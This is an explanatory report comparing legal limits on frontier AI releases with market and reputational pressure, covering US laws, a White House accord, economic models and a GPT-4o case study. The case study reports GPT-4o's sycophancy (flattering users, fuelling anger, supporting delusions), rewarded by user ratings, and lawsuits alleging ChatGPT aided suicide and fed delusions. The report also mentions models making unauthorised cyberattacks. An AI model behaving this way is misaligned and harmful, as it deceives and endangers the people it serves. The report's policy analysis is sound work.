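# Legal limits on frontier AI releases compared with market and reputational accountability

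## Who decides on a release and what can restrain them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current ones can write software, work through long problems step by step and operate other programs. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train models at or near this level of capability and are called frontier developers. They decide whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model. Legal limits can restrain these decisions, as can pressure from people who can withdraw their money, work or good opinion. A legal limit is a binding rule or order on release or safety choices, backed by penalties or a court.

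Most American bills to regulate frontier AI define it first by the amount of computation used in training, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry rules up to June 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some bills add a threshold for computing cost or revenue. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The European Union sets a lower computing threshold and can also designate a smaller model directly. Computation is only a rough measure of danger, but a company can count operations before anyone has tested what the model can do.

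### From training to withdrawal

A release decision is usually a series of choices. During training, the company chooses how large a model to build, what to train it on and whether to continue if early tests look bad, and nobody outside need know the work is under way. The company may then use the model internally, before or without releasing it. This stage can be risky even without customers, because the model may already be writing the company's code and running on its networks. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, notes that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which a model can do without having any customers.

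In many cases, the developer then opens the model only to chosen partners, testers or government bodies. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. At general release, anyone can subscribe or pay to build the model into a product.

A developer's ability to withdraw a model after release depends on how it released it. If the model runs only on servers the developer controls, the developer can add restrictions later or switch it off. If the developer has published the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), other people hold copies and withdrawal achieves little.

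Customers, investors and reporters learn very little about a model during training and internal use and learn the most at general release, so their pressure tends to come late. A law can reach the earlier stages, but only if it requires the company to tell someone what it is doing during them.

### Legal instruments

Legislators have five main tools:

- Prior approval: the company may not release a model until an authority or licensed auditor has cleared it.
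- Disclosure duties: the company must publish its safety framework, the document stating which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, and must usually report serious incidents as well.
- A duty to follow one's own published rules: the company writes its safety framework itself, and the law penalises departures from it.
- Withdrawal orders: a regulator or court tells the company to restrict a model or take it off the market.
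- Fines: the state takes money from a company that breaks any of these rules.

The stronger legal limits proposed for frontier AI have mostly failed to become law in American states. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the state laws passed since then mainly require safety frameworks, risk assessments and publication. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit that requirement. Legislators in California and New York also drafted requirements for outside evaluation but removed them before the bills were signed, though Illinois kept its requirement. CSIS concludes that the heaviest approaches failed and that the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law.

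Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, has features of both law and market accountability. A court can compel a company to pay, but the release decision remains entirely the company's. The company bases that decision on a guess at what a bad outcome might cost, much as it would with the risk of losing customers. If the guess is too low, the court can respond only after the harm is done. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes a draft federal bill of this type, the CLAIM Act, which would make a developer liable when its system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person.

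### Market and reputational channels

Market discipline means that a company gains or loses customers, capital or insurance cover because of its safety conduct. Consumers can cancel a subscription. Business and government buyers can write safety terms into a contract or refuse to renew it, and they have more bargaining power than any single consumer. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, already advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. Investors can sell their stakes or demand better terms in the next funding round. Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover. Staff often know things that outsiders don't, and they can object, resign or speak out, with the press making what they know public.

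Law can strengthen some of these channels. Most of the frameworks that CSIS compared protect whistleblowers, for instance, although New York's does not.

Economists measure such pressure by the reputational penalty, which is the fall in a company's value after misconduct beyond its fines, damages and repair costs. This penalty is harder to observe when a company's shares do not trade publicly. Such companies often describe their size by a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, rather than audited annual revenue. Third-party harm poses a different problem, because the people harmed neither buy from the company nor invest in it, and so have no business or investment to withdraw. For example, a hospital might lose its records to an attacker who used an AI model from a company the hospital has no subscription with.

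### The position in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires approval before a frontier model's release. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government access before release, CSIS reports. The scheme gives officials no power to block a release. By June, the federal body that tests models, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements for such early access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing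 of 24 November. The government did impose a binding restriction through export controls, with a directive of 12 June that blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who are not US citizens.

US states and the EU impose binding duties specific to frontier developers. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Tam also lists Connecticut, which has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

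The administration has tried to preempt the state laws, which means displacing them with federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration has so far used an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

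### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

What the federal government has instead is a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a document with the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the signatures as those of Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. (The Associated Press report in CityNews names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in place of Brockman.)

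The word "superintelligence" in the accord's name ordinarily means AI that exceeds human intelligence. But on the day of the signing Trump also ordered the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law allows, so the accord concerns today's frontier models as well as any later ones.

Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also see to it that its models do not hack into systems.
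2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers training, which customer pressure usually doesn't affect. The third is less strict than it sounds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. None of the four layers makes release depend on the auditor's verdict, and audit reports go to the company's own board. Customers who never see those reports have little basis for deciding whether to stay with the company, though the signatories say the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence.

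The parties describe the commitment as "morally binding." In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," though the commitment's text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The administration has followed up on the accord, though slowly. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports, citing a White House statement, that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates. Each company is to have an internal team and an external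 auditor in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have held a first compliance review by a board committee. The accord sets no penalty for missing these dates, though a company that misses them faces embarrassment and perhaps irritation from the White House.

### What the midterm elections changed

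*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. From January 2027 they will control the committees, the hearing calendar and the power of subpoena. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request for now, but once the Democrats who sent it chair committees, they can demand documents and testimony. WilmerHale expects them to ask how companies test models before release. These powers will change what outsiders can find out, which could matter to customers and investors as much as to legislators.

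Federal preemption has also become less likely. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to what the industry wanted, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a rewrite that would leave stricter state laws in force. The states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before.

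A binding federal limit on releases is still some way off. Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and 56 senators are four short of the 60 that most bills need. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation, according to National Law Review. Investors nonetheless seem to have taken the prospect seriously. Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead* attributes a heavy sell-off in technology shares on 5 November to fear of mandatory testing and stricter liability. That explanation is open to doubt, because a single day's trading is hard to explain and chipmakers fell hardest. If it is right, investors marked companies down because they expected safety rules, which is close to the reverse of market discipline.

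### Who wants what

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders want binding federal law, as do the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits. They argue that companies that themselves warn of catastrophe cannot be the only judges of whether to continue, especially as their models become harder to oversee. Sanders goes furthest of the four, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Legal limits also have less expected supporters. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and the Utah bill that failed came from a Republican, Doug Fiefia. The White House had told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

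Trump favours what he calls "self-policing". Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised over $100 million by late 2025, has campaigned against state rules. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports the fund's argument that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China win the race for AI leadership. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, takes a softer position. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel that federal preemption "for its own sake" is not the aim and that companies need one consistent national standard, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* makes a purer case for markets, but it is about election misinformation, not the release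 of models.

The developers do not divide clearly into two sides. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, then signed an accord that includes the possibility of making its terms law. Anthropic, which also signed, has proposed its own transparency framework for legislators to adopt, which would require disclosures only from the largest developers.

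## The economic argument about reputation and law

Supporters of self-policing expect a developer with a valuable reputation to protect it. Economists have worked out the conditions under which a firm will do so. Many ordinary products meet these conditions, but frontier models fit several of them poorly.

### Why firms keep promises that no court enforces

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) consider a product whose quality buyers can't check beyond some minimum before they pay. No court enforces the seller's promises, and managers care only about money. Buyers freely tell each other everything, which makes reputation more effective because a firm that cheats one customer in this period loses all of them in the next.

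Even then, reputation can fail. Under perfect competition the price just covers the firm's costs, so the firm gives up no profit by losing future sales. It earns more by selling shoddy goods once at the full price and then leaving the industry. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything above the minimum quality, so the better product disappears from the market.

A higher price solves the problem. If the price is far enough above the costs that the firm could recover by leaving the industry, the firm earns extra profit for as long as customers trust it. Klein and Leffler show that it keeps its quality up only if this future profit is worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. Write π for the extra profit in an honest period, C for the profit from one period of cheating, and r for the interest rate per period. The firm stays honest if

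π / r > C / (1 + r).

At an interest rate of 5%, a firm would gain from cheating for one period only if cheating brought in more than 21 times that period's honest profit. Klein and Leffler compare the higher price to "protection money" that consumers pay for good conduct.

Some of their refinements matter for AI. A firm that expects its sales to grow needs a smaller premium because it has more future profit to lose. A developer that runs at a loss today can therefore still have a lot to lose. A firm with many products also has more to lose, provided that customers punish the whole company. Google, for example, could lose advertising and cloud business over a bad model.

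The argument fails when everyone knows the date on which a firm will stop trading. The firm has no future sales to lose by cheating in its final period, so buyers won't pay for quality then. That leaves it no reason to maintain quality in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date prevents this. But a developer that is about to run out of money, or that expects its next model to end the competition permanently, has some of the incentives of a firm in its last period.

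The theory also concerns promises to buyers, who eventually find out whether they got what they paid for. Harm to third parties isn't part of that bargain, and giving customers better information doesn't change that.

### The release decision as an inequality

The same reasoning fits a release. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend several more months on safety work. Four quantities matter to the company:

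- g is what it gains by taking the shortcut and releasing now.
- p is the added chance of serious harm.
- d is the chance that outsiders learn of the harm and blame the company.
- L is the future profit it then loses.

The company expects to lose p·d·L, so it takes the shortcut if g > p·d·L. Society bears the total harm, H, whether or not anyone traces it to the company, and is worse off if p·H > g. (This test is rough. Some of g may be sales taken from rivals, which are no gain to society, while the test also leaves out what users gain from having the model sooner.)

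The following figures are invented. Let g be $0.5 billion, p 2%, d 0.5, L $20 billion and H $100 billion. The expected harm, pH, is $2 billion, so the shortcut leaves society $1.5 billion worse off, net of the gain g.

| Case | d | L | Expected loss, p·d·L | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | $20bn | $0.2bn | Releases |
| Full disclosure | 1 | $20bn | $0.4bn | Releases |
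| Larger loss of profit | 0.5 | $60bn | $0.6bn | Holds back |

Full disclosure doubles the expected loss but doesn't stop the release, because the informed customers still don't take enough business away. Disclosure would change the company's decision only if L were between $25 billion and $50 billion. Below that range the company releases even when everyone knows, and above it the company holds back anyway.

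With the starting figures, the company would accept any added risk p below g/(d·L), which is 5%, while society should accept only a p below g/H, which is 0.5%. Any shortcut with an added risk between those two figures is profitable for the company but harmful overall. Raising L to $60 billion lowers the company's limit to about 1.7%, which is enough to stop this release but not one with an added risk of 1%.

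The two limits coincide only if d·L equals H, which here requires L to be $200 billion. Nothing in the market pushes L toward that figure. H could rise to a trillion dollars without changing the company's calculation, unless its customers, investors or staff care about strangers. Some do, but how much business they will give up for strangers is an open question.

Reputational pressure can also make a company too cautious. A chatbot may say something embarrassing that hurts nobody and still drive customers away. In that case d·L is larger than H, and the company may withhold a model that would have done good. For internal use, the pressure is much more likely to be too weak, since d is close to zero when outsiders don't know that the model exists.

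### When companies share a reputation

The argument so far assumes that the company that causes the harm bears the whole loss of reputation. Klein and Leffler note that this fails when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, because poor quality then reduces sales for every firm in the industry. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993, published in the Review of Economic Studies in 1996) analyzes the case where people know only part of an individual's record and infer the rest from what they know about the group.

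In Tirole's model a customer decides whether to trust a supplier with a valuable job or only with a lesser one. Some suppliers never cheat and some always do. The interesting ones are opportunists, who cheat if it pays. In the simplest version, a customer has a chance x of finding out that a supplier has cheated before. Opportunists can stay honest only if

G < x·δ·(B − b),

where G is the gain from cheating, B and b are what the supplier earns from the better and the lesser job, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. This has much the same shape as the release inequality: the gain on one side, and the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss on the other.

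The new element is that a second outcome can be stable under the same conditions. If customers expect cheating, they offer only the lesser job, even to suppliers with clean records. Suppliers then gain nothing from a clean record, so opportunists cheat, which confirms the customers' suspicion.

A group can fall from the good outcome into the bad one and stay there. Tirole supposes that for one period the gain from cheating is so large that everyone who can be tempted cheats. Their records now count against them, so they have little reason to reform. Customers can't tell innocent newcomers from the old offenders, so they distrust the newcomers too. If the distrust will last long enough, the newcomers also gain too little from honesty, so they cheat and the next generation is distrusted in turn. A crackdown that lasts a single period can fail because it ends before trust can return. This result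 depends on slow turnover in the group, and Tirole presents it as an example, not a general law.

Tirole wrote about corrupt officials and about workers within a firm, so applying his model to rival AI companies extends it. The model fits only in part, because there are few frontier developers and customers know very well which company made which model. But customers mostly don't know how carefully each company tests, so an accident at one developer may make them suspicious of all.

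This weakens the incentive in the hypothetical example. If an accident would cost the industry $60 billion in future profit and five developers would share the loss equally, the company responsible would lose only $12 billion. Its expected loss falls to $0.12 billion, so it releases the model. If the accident then happens, the other four developers lose a total of $48 billion, although they had no part in the decision.

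Those four have a good reason to want common rules. Tirole points out that managers can protect a firm's reputation by dismissing a worker they learn is cutting corners. Anthropic can't dismiss xAI from the industry, but a regulator with the power to refuse approval could do something similar. Disclosure duties also help, because the more customers know about each company's own conduct, the less they need to judge it by the conduct of its rivals.

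### When a rival may release first

The gain from a shortcut also depends on what competitors do. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models this as a race between two companies. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete, but it makes the logic of a race unusually explicit.

Each company chooses a time t at which to release. The quality of its model, q, rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Whoever releases first takes a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other company gets the rest. If both release together they split the market equally. A company's profit is

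e^(−rt) · v(q(t)) · s,

where the first term discounts later profit, v is the value of the model to customers and s is the company's market share. The harm to society falls as quality rises, and neither company counts it.

Suppose both companies plan to release on the same day. Either could release a day earlier with an almost identical model and raise its share from a half to α. The other would then plan to release a day before that. They keep moving their dates earlier until the model is so poor that releasing it first is worth no more than letting the rival go first and following later with a better one.

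In Qi's baseline, the first company gets 70% of the market. Qi measures time in arbitrary units and defines welfare as the value to customers minus the harm.

| Arrangement | Release time | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| No regulation | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Credible commitments to wait | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum standard set at the best level | 2.64 | 0.705 |

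Under the formulas behind these figures, unregulated companies release at about 32% of the highest possible quality, when it would be best to release at about 93%. The tax makes each company pay for the harm but doesn't remove the reward for going first, so it closes only 54% of the gap in welfare. A minimum standard closes the whole gap if the regulator sets it correctly. If the regulator sets it too high, companies wait longer than they should.

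Credible commitments do almost as well as the ideal standard in this example because the race between companies causes nearly all the damage, while their indifference to third parties causes very little. A company with no rival would also wait until 2.40, even if it cared nothing for third parties, because a better model earns more.

That conclusion depends heavily on Qi's assumption that a better model is a safer one. The assumption is reasonable for errors and for weaknesses that more testing would remove, but much less reasonable for Mythos, which was dangerous because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. If harm grows with capability, a company that waits for higher quality may release a more dangerous model.

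A commitment is credible in Qi's sense if others can see a company break it and can punish the company for it. The White House accord is weak on both counts because its audit reports are private and it sets no penalty. In the model, companies that can break their promises freely release at 0.38, the same as if they had promised nothing.

Qi's most surprising claim is that a fixed waiting period would give the public a worse model without delaying its release. Under such a rule, a company announces that its model is finished, stops developing it and waits to release it. Qi argues that companies would then race to announce first, so they would stop development earlier and release on the same date as before. This requires that development stops during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes with the announcement. The proof also seems to have a gap. In Qi's appendix,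 the wait reduces the payoffs from leading and from following by the same proportion, which should leave the announcement at 0.38 and delay the release without changing quality. The warning about companies freezing a model too early is still sensible, but Qi's economic model doesn't establish it.

Qi also finds that more competitors mean earlier releases. This follows from assuming that the first company keeps the same share however many rivals there are, while the rest divide what remains.

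The race raises g in the release inequality. In the invented example, the threat of losing $60 billion in future profit stopped a shortcut worth $0.5 billion. If a rival is a few weeks from releasing and waiting would cost the company $1 billion, the same threat no longer works. A rule that binds every developer lowers g again, because no rival can get ahead by skipping the safety work. But it has to bind them all, and Qi points out that companies may release earlier in places where the rule doesn't apply.

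### Liability compared with regulation

Liability adds another cost to the company's side of the inequality. Let ℓ be the chance that victims sue and win, and D the amount the company then pays. The company now takes the shortcut only if

g > p·(d·L + ℓ·D).

With the starting figures, if ℓ is 0.5 and D is $40 billion, the expected loss rises from $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion and the company holds the model back, which it didn't do under full disclosure. If ℓ is only 0.1, the expected loss is $0.28 billion and the company releases the model.

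In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal article 1984), Shavell identified four considerations that determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay, whether it will be sued, and what each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when companies understand a risk better than officials do, because liability lets the companies choose the precautions. Frontier developers know more than officials about their own models, but not necessarily about conditions outside the company, such as how well hospitals protect their networks. An agency that tests models from several developers can also learn things that no single developer can. Developers' knowledge still favours liability, but less strongly than the industry tends to suggest.

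Companies' limited ability to pay for harm is an argument for regulation. A company can't lose more than it has, so once the possible harm exceeds its assets, further increases in harm don't affect its decisions. Even a very valuable developer might be unable to pay for the worst outcomes that developers themselves describe.

The chance that a developer will escape a suit also supports legal limits on releases. Someone who loses money to a fraudster may never learn that an AI model wrote the messages, let alone whose model it was. If the victim finds out, the developer can blame the fraudster, and a court has to decide whether another model would have helped just as much. The developer may also hold most of the records that would settle that question. The draft CLAIM Act would make some of these cases easier for victims to win.

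Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this point about very unlikely events, for which lawsuits may be cheaper. The advantage is smaller than usual for frontier AI because there are only a few developers to supervise. Liability is also poorly suited to a rare event if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

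Whether liability or regulation works better therefore depends on the harm. Liability suits a case where a model gives one customer bad tax advice, because the loss is limited, the victim knows whom to sue, and the developer can pay. After a large cyberattack or a pandemic, the developer may be unable to pay for the damage, and victims may be unable to prove who caused it. These are strong reasons to prefer regulation, and the main argument against it is that developers know more than regulators. Shavell similarly thought the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

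Legislators can also combine safety rules with liability. The rules can then be somewhat looser than they would need to be on their own, because the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum where they know more than the regulator does.

### The case against law

None of this shows that a regulator would make better decisions than the companies. Regulators make mistakes in both directions, and the invented example can include them. Suppose a prior approval rule stops 80% of harmful shortcuts, each of which would have left society $1.5 billion worse off. Suppose it also wrongly stops 20% of harmless releases, at a cost of $1 billion each. If s is the share of releases that are harmful shortcuts, the rule pays when

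0.8 × 1.5 × s > 0.2 × 1 × (1 − s),

which means that s must be more than one in seven.

A less accurate regulator is worth having only if a larger share of releases is harmful. If the rule catches only 40% of harmful shortcuts and wrongly stops half of the harmless releases, it is worth having only when more than 45% of releases are harmful. If a harmful shortcut puts $1 trillion at risk instead of $100 billion, though, the first regulator is worth having even when only about one release in 80 is harmful. People who disagree about AI regulation often disagree about these inputs, and nobody has measured them. The share s should also count only the shortcuts that reputation and liability haven't already stopped. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the scheme.

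There are good reasons to expect high error rates. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. An official deciding whether to approve a model under these conditions may be guessing. Officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice when they delay a useful model, such as one that might have found and fixed software flaws before attackers used them.

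Rules also become outdated. A specific rule, such as a requirement to test every model by a fixed protocol, makes clear what companies must do and is easy to enforce. But Schuett and colleagues warn that such a rule can soon be out of date, and companies may keep complying after the test has stopped measuring anything important. A threshold based on training computation has the same weakness if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation. In a related argument about safety regulation in general, the Cato Institute has said that governments should intervene where the benefits exceed the costs, and should set performance goals instead of prescribing technology.

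A broad principle, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, lasts longer than a specific rule, but it costs more to enforce and leaves companies less certain of what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues would still begin with binding principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as officials learn more. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they don't regard the regulator's ignorance as a reason to leave matters to the companies.

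The third objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The objection applies to principles because they leave a lot to be settled between the regulator and the industry. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the idea its classic form. Capture can happen without bribery. A rule may be worth billions to a handful of companies and only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the companies hire lobbyists and follow every draft, while most of the public never hears of it. The regulator also depends on the industry for information and often for experienced staff, some of whom hope to go back.

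A rule captured by industry can be too weak, giving companies official approval for what they were already doing. It can also be too strict in a way that favors incumbents. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would barely affect a large developer but could keep a new competitor from starting. Critics of licensing reasonably ask why OpenAI recommended it in 2023.

The recent American record fits the first kind of capture better than the second, since the state laws mostly require what large developers were already doing and Anthropic's proposal would exempt small ones. This is still a problem for supporters of law, because a weak rule may reassure customers and so reduce market pressure on developers.

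Barriers to entry might even make releases safer, according to the theories described above. Companies with fewer competitors earn more, so they have more to lose from a scandal. Klein and Leffler note that a regulator may also need such profits to enforce its own standards. In Qi's model, having fewer companies also slows the race. Customers would face higher prices and less choice, and a regulator trying to judge whether the extra safety was worth it would have to get most of the figures from the incumbents.

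## Customers as a check: GPT-4o and the Pentagon dispute

Customer pressure should work best when a product harms its own users and they can see the fault themselves. GPT-4o came close to meeting both conditions. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model seeks human approval, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

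OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this change, together with several others, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

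Before the launch, results from OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

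The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread public complaints before the rollback, including reports that the model had supported delusions.

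Users approved of the update in a test but objected to it in public within days. One likely reason is that people in a test see only the answers addressed to them, and they enjoy being praised. The praise looks much worse when thousands of people post their examples side by side. If that is right, a company can't find this kind of fault by asking customers one at a time whether they are satisfied.

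The quick withdrawal was a success for public pressure, but an easy one. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version to go back to. In the release inequality, the gain from keeping the faulty update was close to zero. OpenAI also promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### Users ask for the old model back

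The next protest pushed OpenAI the other way. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. Many users were angry anyway, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within a day Sam Altman said paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and the company restored it within days. It then made GPT-5 warmer too, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

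These customers were asking for the less safe product by OpenAI's own measure. Not all of them wanted flattery. Some found GPT-5 curt, some had built their work around the old model, and others resented losing it without notice. OpenAI restored the ordinary GPT-4o, without the April update. But it faced the same commercial pressure whatever the customers' reasons, because it could keep some subscribers happy by offering a model it had just replaced with a less sycophantic one.

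On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that figure understates the model's popularity among people who had access, since only paying customers could choose it. Customers protested again, and this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. By then about a dozen lawsuits centred on GPT-4o. OpenAI gave low use and improvements in its newer models as its reasons, so it is unclear whether the lawsuits affected the decision.

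### The wrongful-death suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and drawn him further into despair. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, under which a seller can be liable for a defective product even if the seller took care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

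According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family also alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, but used such technology against requests for copyrighted material and not for conversations about self-harm. In an amended complaint, the parents also allege that OpenAI loosened the model's instructions on suicide twice in the year before Adam died.

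Their allegation about testing bears most directly on the release decision. The Raines say OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that the family's lawyers intend to prove the company rushed the product to market for money. If they are right, this was the kind of race that Qi models.

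OpenAI disputes this. When the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had complained about a one-week test, the company replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

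Customers had no way to check either account when GPT-4o came out, because they could judge how the model talked but not how many weeks OpenAI had spent testing it. Even the faults they could see didn't visibly slow the company's growth. In their petition to have the cases managed together, plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025, more than 200 million above OpenAI's estimate for March. The sycophantic update came between those dates.

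The courts have moved slowly. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought twelve suits together in San Francisco, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned a trial judge. In October lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On 1 December 2026, fifteen months after the Raines sued, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

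One of the few rulings so far allowed two cases about the same deaths to continue side by side. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Her estate sued in state court, and his sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused on 13 April 2026 to dismiss the case brought by the son's estate as a duplicate. The judge didn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

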